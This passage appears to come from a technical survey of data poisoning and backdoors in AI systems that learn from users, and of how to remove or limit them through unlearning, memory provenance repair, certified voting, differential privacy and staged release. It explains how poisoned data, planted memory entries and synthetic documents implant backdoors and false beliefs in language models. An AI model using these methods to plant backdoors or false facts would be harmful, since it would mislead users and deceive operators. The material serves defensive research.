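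The researchers offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short correction doesn't reach far enough. They also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect. A model with two weights shows why:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₂ be 1 when a backdoor's cue is present and 0 otherwise, and let w₂ be its weight. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero for every example without the cue. If poisoning has set w₂ to 3, it will still be 3 after any amount of training on clean data. Large networks don't separate so neatly, but in an experiment with linear regression, the correction the model needed was almost at right angles to the one that training on clean data produced.

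*MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning worked varied considerably with the type of attack, even when the operator had identified all the poison. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a demanding test of unlearning because the harm is a behaviour the model has derived from the poisoned examples. A model that no longer repeats those examples may therefore still be influenced by them.

### When only some of the bad data are known

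An operator will rarely have a complete list of bad items. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) coined the term corrective unlearning for removing the effect of bad data when only part of it has been identified. The aim is to restore correct answers on affected inputs without worsening answers on other inputs, even when the operator has found only a small share of the bad items.

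When someone asks a company to delete personal data, the company knows which records are involved. Retraining without them gives the ideal result, which methods that use less computation are designed to approximate. But if the list of harmful items is incomplete, the retrained model will learn the remaining ones again.

Goel and colleagues tested whether discarding only some of the poisoned data would remove a backdoor from an image classifier. They added a small white pattern to 500 of 50,000 training images, or 1%, and labelled all 500 as the same class. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement when the researchers had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. Even at 80%, the remaining 100, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to keep the backdoor. Similarly, finding 400 of 500 bad conversations could still leave a backdoor in place.

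Retraining worked better when the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, as careless annotators might. The classifier improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels. Correctly labeled pictures of cats contradict the mislabeled ones, but no correctly labeled picture contains the white pattern.

One method removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, looks for weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the data as a whole. If B is a weight's importance for the bad examples and A its importance for all the data, SSD changes only those weights for which B > αA, and multiplies each of them by

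min(λA/B, 1)

The developer chooses α and λ. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important for the bad examples as for the training data overall shrinks to 1/800 of its size, while one that is five times as important doesn't change. SSD doesn't retrain the model, so the model doesn't learn again from poison that hasn't been identified.

SSD did not correct the model's confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights stood out in the backdoored model, some with ratios around 800, but the confusion was spread more evenly across the weights, and no ratio reached 200. In the backdoor test, SSD also lowered the smaller classifier's accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 points, from 90.5%.

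*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced this damage. It changed how SSD measures importance so that fewer weights receive extreme scores by mistake. It also chose settings automatically, using the model's behaviour on the known poison as a guide to the unknown poison and then going slightly further as a safety margin. In tests where anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images had been identified, the method restored the correct answer for 93.72% of images with the cue, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

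*Potion* answers the backdoor half of Goel and colleagues' challenge well, but it keeps SSD's assumption that the harm is concentrated in a few unusual weights. That may be true of a chatbot's response to a rare cue, but it seems less likely to be true of flattery, because flattery affects answers on every subject.

Sometimes the operator no longer has even the known bad items, perhaps because a customer has deleted the chat. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, called RELOAD, which uses the total gradient saved at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient of the remaining data from this total gives the gradient of the deleted data. For a single weight, if the saved total is 2 and the remaining data contribute −3, the deleted data contributed 5. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent using the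 deleted data's gradient, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains briefly on the remaining data.

RELOAD removed knowledge of chosen people from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, in under eight minutes, changing less than 7% of the weights. Newatia and colleagues report that the method also works when the operator has identified only 10% of the corrupted data. The operator of the retailer's assistant would presumably need a saved gradient for each of the 48 updates, because each update used different data.

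### Whether unlearning lasts in language models

Thota and Nilizadeh's main method is among the more complete attempts to repair poisoned language models. They poisoned the examples used to train nine models to summarise documents, so that the summaries reversed the tone of the original, became toxic, changed facts or favoured some groups of people. Their detector checks the most influential 20% of training examples for those four problems. They then run up to 50 steps of gradient ascent on the flagged examples, and restore an earlier checkpoint if summary quality drops too far.

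One paper reports that 92.6% of flagged examples were poisoned and that unlearning removed the harmful behaviour in 85.3% of cases, with almost no loss of quality. Retraining without the flagged examples removed it in all cases. In the paper's direct comparison, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Both also require running the detector first, which takes another 14 minutes. This saving is much smaller than the fourfold to sixfold one claimed elsewhere in the paper. The advantage is clearer for larger models, where unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

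For one model, the detector's reported recall is 93%, but only 86% of the examples that reversed the tone were among the most influential 20%. A filter limited to that 20% cannot find more than 86% of the poisoned examples. If 93% is the share of those 86% that it caught, the overall recall is about 80%. The detector also benefited from checks designed for the four kinds of harm that the researchers had planted. Its test for false facts compares a summary with its source document, so it cannot check a customer's message about a helpline number, which has no such document.

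A repaired model that goes on learning may also relearn what was removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines cases in which forgotten content returned after training on harmless data that didn't contain it. Similar sentence structure in the new data and the forgotten content mattered more than a shared topic, which was earlier researchers' explanation. An assistant that had unlearned the false helpline number might therefore relearn it from correct statements of the same form, such as the numbers of local branches.

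*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning can make a model unlikely to state something while leaving much of the underlying structure intact, and that related training can then push the model back towards stating it. The theory covers knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, which is how a deployed system would normally acquire a false fact in its weights.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several methods for removing a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. After 200 further training steps, nearly all of the model's performance on the subject had returned. One method, K-FADE, resisted relearning better when the new training used general Wikipedia text, but not when it used related documents. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise found that a few related examples restored the removed knowledge completely, while unrelated ones did not restore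 it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a recovery rate of more than 88% from a study by Deeb and Roger. They divided the forgotten facts into two groups, retrained the model on one, and checked whether the other came back. This test is more informative than retraining on all the forgotten material, as *BLADE* (2026) did, because any model can learn facts it is taught again.

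Deeb and Roger's result mainly concerns facts that models learned in their original training. One of their four datasets instead used invented birthdays, which the model learned through fine-tuning. After the researchers corrected an error in that dataset, their attack could no longer recover the birthdays. Recently learned falsehoods may therefore be easier to remove permanently than older knowledge, although this was one dataset of simple facts.

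A developer who controls the weights can also save the unlearning adjustment and add it to the model again after further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* reports that this still reduced the unwanted knowledge, even in models that had trained directly on the forgotten material. The operator of the retailer's assistant could do this after every five-hour update and check each time that the false number has not returned. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would stay accurate after hundreds of these repairs.

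Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *SoK* (2025) points to work in which attackers made a model worse by poisoning the material submitted for unlearning. A fraudster could, for example, report the correct helpline number as false so that the system forgets it. Unlearning requests therefore need as much checking as new information does.

### Conclusions that outlive their source

In a memory store, deleting the customer's note doesn't change any summary or reply template that the assistant has already written from it.

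In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, by deleting or correcting source items or changing the software tools that stored procedures relied on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available afterwards, and in every system more than 92% of later actions still used invalid information.

Researchers in artificial intelligence addressed a version of this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stores every belief together with the reasons for it. The retailer's assistant might have these:

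| Belief | Reasons on record |
|---|---|
| A. The customer's message is reliable | Assumed |
| B. The helpline number ends in 02 | A |
| C. The reply template should show 02 | B |
| D. The helpline opens at nine | A, or the company website |

Doyle's system marks a belief as "in" if at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. When the operator withdraws A, B loses its only reason and goes out, and then C goes out too. D stays in because the website also supports it. The system also has to reject circular support. Without this check, if the template later became a second reason for believing B, B and C could keep each other in after A was withdrawn.

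Johan de Kleer's 1986 version records the sets of assumptions from which each belief follows. B and C follow from {customer}, while D follows from either {customer} or {website}. To find which beliefs remain without the customer's message, the system crosses out every set that contains it. It can compare several possible situations this way without reworking the reasons each time. However, the number of sets can double with each new assumption.

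Database engineers use a similar idea to recover from intrusions. Suppose an intruder adds a false £1,000 to a bank account, the bank then pays interest on the balance, and another customer changes her address. The log shows that the interest was calculated from the false balance, so recovery reverses both the deposit and the interest. It then reruns the interest payment with the correct balance and leaves the new address alone. Restoring the previous night's backup would also have erased the new address.

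Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, apply selective re-execution to agents that use language models. Their method starts with memories that someone has already identified as faulty:

1. It follows the recorded links from each faulty memory to the claims, plans, actions and new memories that depended on it.
2. It keeps any of these that has independent support from an unaffected source.
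3. It deletes the faulty memories and quarantines derived ones that still contain a suspect detail, such as a number or date.
4. It repeats only those affected steps that could change the final answer.

In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time. The method kept every harmless memory and made 41.8% fewer calls to a language model. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which recomputed more of the agent's work. On 50 harder cases, the method recovered 68% of answers and failures recurred in 5.9%.

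Its test for independent support is lenient. If a travel plan specifies a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from a faulty memory. A derived memory also stays active if it contains no suspect number, date or similar detail, so a false rule such as "customers' messages override the website" could stay active.

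Zhao and colleagues put safety first. Their method takes every affected item out of service at once, rebuilds what it can from valid sources, and returns an item to use only after testing it. Since rebuilding costs money, it chooses the set of repairs with the highest total of

value − λ × cost

subject to the rule that an item can return only if everything it depends on does too. Let λ be 1. A summary worth 2 that costs 4 to rebuild is not worth repairing alone. But if a template worth 6 that costs 3 depends on that summary, repairing both gives a total of 1, so the method repairs both.

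No invalid item remained available after this procedure, but the design guarantees that if the records of influence are complete. Useful items were much harder to save. After deletions, the method rebuilt 22.4% of the items it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, because many derived items made no sense without the deleted source.

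Both methods depend on provenance links that many products don't record. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that condensing memories into summaries hampers tracing and can also rule out this kind of repair.

Inspecting the text is a poor substitute. The developers of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for agents' memory operations, planted 30 hostile entries in a memory store and scored each recovery method by

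harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing and wiping the memory store both score 0, because the first removes no poison and the second keeps no useful memory. A method that removes 90% of the poison, keeps 80% of the useful memory and has a resistance of 0.5 scores about 0.42. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because they were designed to find hidden commands and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false facts. Provenance records worked best, though the same developers had built both the record format and the benchmark.

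### Actions already taken

These remedies repair the system but don't help the people it has already misled. If the assistant has a million conversations a day and gives out the false number in 1 of every 10,000, it misleads about 1,000 people in ten days. Rolling back 48 updates protects future callers but not those 1,000, some of whom may have given their card details to a fraudster. Wang and colleagues' method regenerates only the agent's last answer, leaving earlier ones uncorrected even in the same session.

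An agent that acts through software tools can do more lasting damage. It may have sent emails, cancelled a flight or added insecure code to a customer's product, and other systems may have acted on the results. Wang and colleagues state that their rollback cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent. Repeating a step can make matters worse, because an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. Their method therefore requires either a tool that the operator can reset or a compensating action (a new action meant to offset the old one).

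A compensating action rarely restores the original situation. The retailer can refund a mistaken charge, but if it cancelled a traveller's flight, the seat may be gone. It can send a correction to everyone who received the false number if it recorded who they were, but it can't take back card details that a fraudster has already seen.

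## Can damage be limited without knowing which data are bad?

Some harm is permanent by the time anyone finds it, so developers also try to limit in advance what bad data can do. Several methods do this without telling good data from bad, by limiting how much a few users can change the system, how much a single update can change it, or how many people an error can reach.

### Separate models and a vote

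Suppose the retailer divides its customers into 50 groups, trains a separate model on each group's conversations, and gives customers the answer that most models choose. When a customer asks for the helpline number, 32 models answer 01 and 18 answer 02. A fraudster whose conversations all belong to one group can change only that group's model. If six models switch from 01 to 02, the vote is 26 to 24 and the answer stays the same. If seven switch, the vote is a 25–25 tie. In general, k corrupted models cannot change the answer if

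V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Here V₁ and V₂ are the vote counts for the two leading answers. The factor of two arises because each switch moves a vote from one answer to the other.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved this guarantee for classifiers, including neural networks. Their method assigns each training example to a group according to its content, so the guarantee is measured in examples rather than people. With 50 groups, a fraudster who wrote 100 conversations would reach about 43 of the models. The retailer can avoid this by assigning whole accounts to groups. The guarantee is then measured in accounts, so a fraudster who opens seven accounts may still reach seven models.

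The main drawback is that each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column shows how many images an attacker could add or delete before fewer than half the test answers were guaranteed to be correct.

| Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images the attacker may add or delete |
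|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None (fewer than half the answers were correct) |

Handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 1,200 models trained on about 50 digits each, the vote was 96% accurate, and half the answers could withstand 448 added or deleted images. If a model needs n examples to learn something, N examples can train about N/n useful models, and an attacker must corrupt roughly half of them to change the vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can improve on such voting by more than a constant factor if its conjecture is true.

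Voting can therefore stop a system from learning rare facts, whether they are true or false. Suppose the helpline number really has changed and some customers tell the assistant the new one. If these customers are spread at random over the 50 groups, about 37 of them must mention the new number before most of the models have been trained on it. Until then, the old number wins the vote. Voting also prevents the system from ever learning a preference held by only one customer.

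According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors if the attacker's cue would fail on models trained without poisoned data. The tennis ball that fooled an ordinary image classifier does not meet this condition. The guarantee covers only one round of training. In later rounds, an error in the combined answer can reach every group, as with SISA's shards.

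Researchers have since refined the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each portion of the data to several models instead of one. The basic guarantee assumes that an attacker can control a model's vote with a single bad example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to measure how well the vote withstands corrupted labels.

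### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, and a change to one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They also distinguish stability, which guarantees that an attacker cannot change the answer at all, from validity, which guarantees that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the vote of 32 to 18, corrupting seven models is enough to create a tie between 01 and 02. But if no model votes for a third number, ending in 99, before the attack, the attacker must corrupt 18 models to make it the outright winner.

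Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with a billion weights and trained an adapter for each copy on its 100 examples. In at least half the test cases, an attacker would have had to corrupt 249 or more examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without training, but the guarantee applies equally to its wrong choices.

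The method also requires a lot of computing. One untrained model took 0.3 seconds to answer, but running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds. With enough hardware, running them in parallel would restore the original speed. A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and the typical guarantee to 163 examples.

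The guarantees were much weaker for models trained on people's preferences between answers, which is closer to learning from users' votes. With 20 models voting, one corrupted example could not change the first token in 86% to 95% of answers, depending on the underlying model. With nine corrupted examples, that share fell to between 10% and 46%.

Voting may still help when the guarantee no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10% of the preference data to make models insert a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. A vote among 20 models can guarantee resistance to at most nine corrupted examples, and this attack used far more. In the worst case for a single model, voting still cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. An attacker who designed the corrupted examples to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

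### A limit on each user's influence

Differential privacy limits each user's influence within a single model. Researchers developed it so that nobody could tell from a system's output whether it had used a particular person's data. The same property limits how much that person can teach the system. For any possible result of training, such as a model that gives out the false number, it requires that

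P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

A smaller ε gives a stricter limit. In the usual method, the developer shortens any user's gradient that exceeds a set length, sums the gradients, and adds random noise. The noise is large enough to hide any one user's contribution but small compared with the combined contribution of many users who teach the same thing.

If k users work together, the limit becomes e^(kε). The table shows how quickly this limit weakens as k grows when ε is 0.1. The last column assumes that, without the group, the system would have had a 0.1% chance of learning the false number.

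| Colluding users | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible chance of learning the false number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 100 | About 22,000 | No limit |

In this example, the calculated limit exceeds 100% once the group reaches 70 users, so the guarantee no longer provides any protection, although the attack may still fail. Most practical versions of the guarantee also allow a small probability that the limit doesn't hold, and this probability grows with the size of the group.

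Repeated learning weakens the limit too. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up over updates. If one customer contributes to all 48 updates in ten days, with ε at 0.1 each time, the total is 4.8 and the factor for that customer is about 120. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but the developer still has to either limit each update more strictly or use the same person's data in fewer updates.

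Differential privacy limits true lessons as much as false ones. If a single customer reports a new helpline number, that report can raise the chance that the system learns it from 0.1% to at most 0.11%. Under this limit, a system can learn what many customers teach it, such as a common way of phrasing a request, but it has to get rare facts from another source.

### An attacker who adapts

Most guarantees against poisoning assume the attacker corrupts the data once, before training starts. An attacker who uses a deployed system can instead watch how it changes and choose the next message accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the harm such an attacker can do.

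In their setting, the learner updates its state θ after each new item of data. Each item has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who knows everything that has happened so far and can choose any item within a permitted range. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm the system does in state θ, z the item the attacker would choose, and θ′ the next state. For any function λ of the state, the long-run average harm is at most

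max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E(λ(θ′)) − λ(θ) ]

E is an average over whether the next item is honest or hostile, and over the honest data. The function λ works like a running balance that rises when an attacker does little harm now in order to put the system into a state that will be harmful later. Over a long period, the increases and decreases in λ almost cancel, so only the actual harm remains in the average. That average cannot exceed the largest value the bracket can take at any single step.

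Suppose an assistant estimates the waiting time on the helpline by moving its estimate, θ, a tenth of the way towards each new report. Honest reports are all 10 minutes, 2% of reports come from an attacker, and the system rejects anything over 60 minutes. Let the harm be the overestimate, θ − 10, and let λ be 10θ. The expected change in λ is then the average report minus θ. The average report is at most 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 11 minutes, so the harm plus the expected change in λ is at most (θ − 10) + (11 − θ) = 1. Whatever the attacker's timing, the assistant overestimates the wait by no more than one minute on average.

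In this example the limit is exact, because an attacker who always reports 60 minutes reaches it. In harder problems a developer can't search through every possible λ, so Bose and colleagues consider only quadratic functions. For classifiers, they also replace some of the exact conditions with looser ones that are easier to compute. The resulting limit is valid but may be much higher than the harm any attacker could do. In tests on image classifiers with 1% to 5% poisoned data, three kinds of attack always did less harm than the limit. Stronger attacks may exist, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the most harm seen in the tests and the limit.

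Developers can also use the limit to set up the learner, for example by choosing a learning rate that balances ordinary accuracy against the worst case. The researchers tuned the learner on similar tasks, because a developer can't know the honest data in advance. They tested the method only on estimating averages and on linear models, including a simple model that scored the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and left deep networks to future work. The limit applies to average harm over time, so it doesn't rule out a short period in which every caller gets the wrong number.

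### Limits on how far the weights may move

A developer can also decide in advance which changes to the weights are acceptable, whatever data caused them. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a permitted range for each weight so that every combination of weights within these ranges meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. After an update, they move any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

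Suppose a model with two weights answers a question correctly when 3w₁ − w₂ is positive, and both weights are now 1. The developer permits w₁ to range from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from 0 to 2.3. The lowest possible result is 3 × 0.8 − 2.3 = 0.1, so the answer is correct for all weights in these ranges. An update that changed the weights to 0.4 and 1.5 would give −0.3, and the answer would be wrong. Moving w₁ back to 0.8, the lower limit of its range, gives 0.9 and makes the answer correct again.

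The requirement must also hold for questions the developer didn't test, so the test result needs a margin. With 1,000 test questions, the calculated worst-case accuracy on the test must be about 93.9% to guarantee 90% on new questions with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only what the requirement includes. For example, if the requirement concerns only refusals of dangerous requests, an update can still change the helpline number. Including the correct number in the requirement protects it from fraudsters but also prevents the assistant from learning a genuine change.

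The permitted ranges can leave little room for learning. In a test on handwritten digits, a model that had learned to recognize two digits reached 20% accuracy when it was then trained on two more. Freezing a few weights that mattered to the first task before calculating the ranges raised this to 39%. Using some data from the new task to choose which weights to leave free raised it to 73%, but the developer of a system that learns from users rarely knows what it will need to learn next. Each further task adds its own ranges, and the weights must stay where all of them overlap. The room for learning can therefore only shrink, unless the developer keeps old data and recalculates the ranges.

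The calculation also becomes less precise in deep or wide networks, because uncertainty about the early layers multiplies through the later ones. The early layers may then become almost frozen. In experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models fixed and trained only a final linear layer to recognise hate speech or the sentiment of a text. The method preserved useful guarantees, sometimes with a small loss on the new task. Calculating such limits for all of a chatbot's weights would be much harder.

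### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method is meant to work even when a malicious trainer has used cryptography to make the backdoor undetectable.

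They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. Suppose it works with the digits 0 to 9, keeps only the last digit of each result, and gets 3 + 4 wrong. The user picks a random digit, such as 5, and asks for 3 + 5 and 4 − 5 instead. The answers are 8 and 9, which the program adds to get 7. Corrupting only 3 + 4 would have no effect here, because the user never asks for that sum. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, and the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random digits and taking the most common answer.

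The method therefore turns one question that an attacker may have chosen into several random questions, which the model usually answers correctly. Asking slight variations of the original question would be less safe, because the attacker could corrupt the model's answers to all of those too.

This works only if a known rule connects the answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or belong to a class that includes small decision trees. The model can be malicious as long as it is accurate on average, and the defender only needs to ask it questions. The methods produce roughly the answer that a clean model would have given, which may not be the true answer.

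A helpline number has no such connection to other facts, so no combination of questions about opening hours, deliveries and refunds would reveal its last two digits. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could protect real systems in future.

### How many people an error reaches

Operators can limit damage more simply by controlling who receives a new lesson and when. A rough estimate of the number of people affected is

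harm = rate of use × share affected × (time to detection + time to repair)

In the earlier example, the false number misled about 100 people a day. Detection took ten days and repair took one, so the total was about 1,100. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, so an operator should give more weight to an answer that exposes someone's card details than to one that gives the wrong opening hours.

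| Measure | What it reduces | What it costs in useful learning |
|---|---|---|
| Confining a lesson to the user who taught it | Share affected | Each user has to teach the system separately |
| Releasing an update in stages | Rate of use while the update is new | Improvements reach most users later |
| Quarantining new items | Share affected before review | True corrections have to wait |
| Keeping permissions out of memory | Seriousness of the harm | The system keeps asking about familiar actions |

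Confining each lesson to the user who taught it works well for preferences, which concern only that user. But an attacker can still plant the same false memory in many people's assistants one at a time, as companies tried to do with web buttons. Confinement works poorly for facts that everyone needs. If a number really changed, a million customers would each have to tell their own copy of the assistant. The operator could share a lesson once enough customers had taught it, but this again favours common facts over rare ones and gives more influence to anyone who opens many accounts. Confinement also fails if the operator later trains a shared model on the private conversations.

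Staged release helps most with common faults. Suppose an update makes 5% of answers harmful, and the operator takes one day to notice the fault and another to repair it. At a million conversations a day, the fault affects 100,000 people. If only 1% of users have the update during those two days, the fault affects 1,000.

The smaller group also provides less evidence of a rare fault. If the false number appears in one of every 10,000 conversations and the operator notices after 50 bad answers, a full release produces those 50 in half a day. Another day for repair brings the total to 150 people. A release to 1% of users would limit the total to 51, but the operator would take 50 days to notice the fault. An operator who ended the trial after two days would have seen about two bad answers and would probably release the update to everyone.

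Trials this long are hard to combine with rapid learning. A product with a five-hour update cycle could produce nine more checkpoints during a two-day trial. If the operator paused learning until each trial ended, the product would have five updates in ten days instead of 48.

Quarantine stores a new item but keeps the system from using it until a person or a gate has checked it. During the delay, other evidence may arrive, such as a complaint that nobody answers the new helpline number. But if 1,000 customers a day ask for the number and a genuine change spends three days in quarantine, 3,000 people receive the old one. An operator might therefore use a short quarantine for urgent facts from a reliable source and a longer one for lessons that would change many answers.

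For agents, the most useful separation may be between memory and permissions. A memory that a supplier is trustworthy can help an agent draft an order, but it should not authorise a payment. The operator can keep permissions in a separate list that the agent cannot edit and have ordinary software check every action against it. A false memory then cannot give the agent new permissions, but it can still lead the agent to send a permitted email to the wrong address or give the wrong helpline number in an answer.

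This separation makes the system somewhat less convenient, because a user who has approved the same payment ten times may have to approve it again. People who get too many such requests may start approving them without reading them. Ghitu and Wicker suggest a more selective approach. In their example, an assistant proposes a bank transfer and marks any detail that a small amount of poisoned training data could have changed, so the user knows what to check. The operator could reserve these checks for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

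### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that continue to learn after release. Providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and education, but usually not a retailer's ordinary support assistant.

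These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices seek authorisation in advance for changes to an AI model. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that limits on the model's weights could help show beforehand that planned updates are safe. The approach suits changes that a developer can describe in advance, but a system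 that learns from its users may also change in ways the developer didn't plan.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and reviews possible defences. It gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary but has no legal force. None of the three texts sets a numerical limit on how much a given number of users may change a system.

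Continual learning also makes it harder to decide which systems a rule covers. Wilf-Townsend points out that some laws, including California's SB 53, cover models based partly on the computing power used to train them. That measure becomes less informative if a model gains abilities after release. Regulators could monitor each user's copy, but this would raise privacy concerns.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent racial discrimination, an insurance software company adapts the model, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to notice or prevent it. The developer knows most about the model but no longer controls what it learns. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable, and notes that the software company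 is also a candidate because it brought the model into a field with known risks.

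## Can a system that learns from users verify truth for itself?

The limits on influence and reach in the previous section hold back true lessons as well as false ones. A system that could verify claims for itself would avoid this problem. It can compare a new claim with four things, and a match shows something different in each case.

| What the system compares the claim with | Example for the helpline number | What a match shows | How a false claim can match |
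|---|---|---|---|
| Its own beliefs | The model already gives this number a high probability | The claim fits earlier learning | Earlier learning was wrong or is out of date |
| Other sources | Forty customers give the same number | The sources agree | They copied each other, or one person wrote them all |
| A trusted record | The company directory lists the number | The record contains the claim | The record is out of date, or someone has altered it |
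| An observation or test | Someone calls the number | What happened on that call | A fraudster answered with the company's name |

### How deeply a model can hold a false fact

A model's own beliefs are a useful check only while they are sound. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly a developer could replace those beliefs. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. These included plausible news from after the model's training data ended and blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

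The researchers compared three methods. The first stated the false claim in a persuasive prompt, and the second edited the weights that seemed to store the true fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that all treated the false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

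A model repeating a claim is weak evidence that it believes the claim, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether the claim affected the model's work on other tasks. They asked a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the models' answers and examined their activations.

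Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Models given the falsehood in a prompt used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually kept it. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense reduced their belief only slightly. When a second model argued against the falsehood over four turns, the trained models often defended it with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In one case, a model's reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F.

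Blatant falsehoods were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A wrong helpline number does not have this weakness, because it conflicts with nothing else the model has learned. However, few attackers could supply 40,000 consistent documents through a support chat. If the number is in a memory store, it enters the model's prompt as text, so the prompting results are probably the better guide. The assistant would use the number, but might drop it if someone objected.

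A false lesson can also damage the model's judgement of other claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a smaller model on one false fact each. They then translated the models' internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared for most falsehoods a copy processed, but not for the one it had learned. The copies also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River.

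A model can even learn to accept whatever appears in one part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. When they put a new false fact there, the model treated it as true in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. It accepted the fact less firmly when users pushed back.

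### What truth probes measure

A developer might hope to find the truth in a model's activations even when its answers are false. A truth probe is a small classifier that learns from the activations for statements already labelled true or false. In its usual form, it calculates

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers chosen to give true statements high scores. The developer then applies the probe to statements that were not used to choose w and b.

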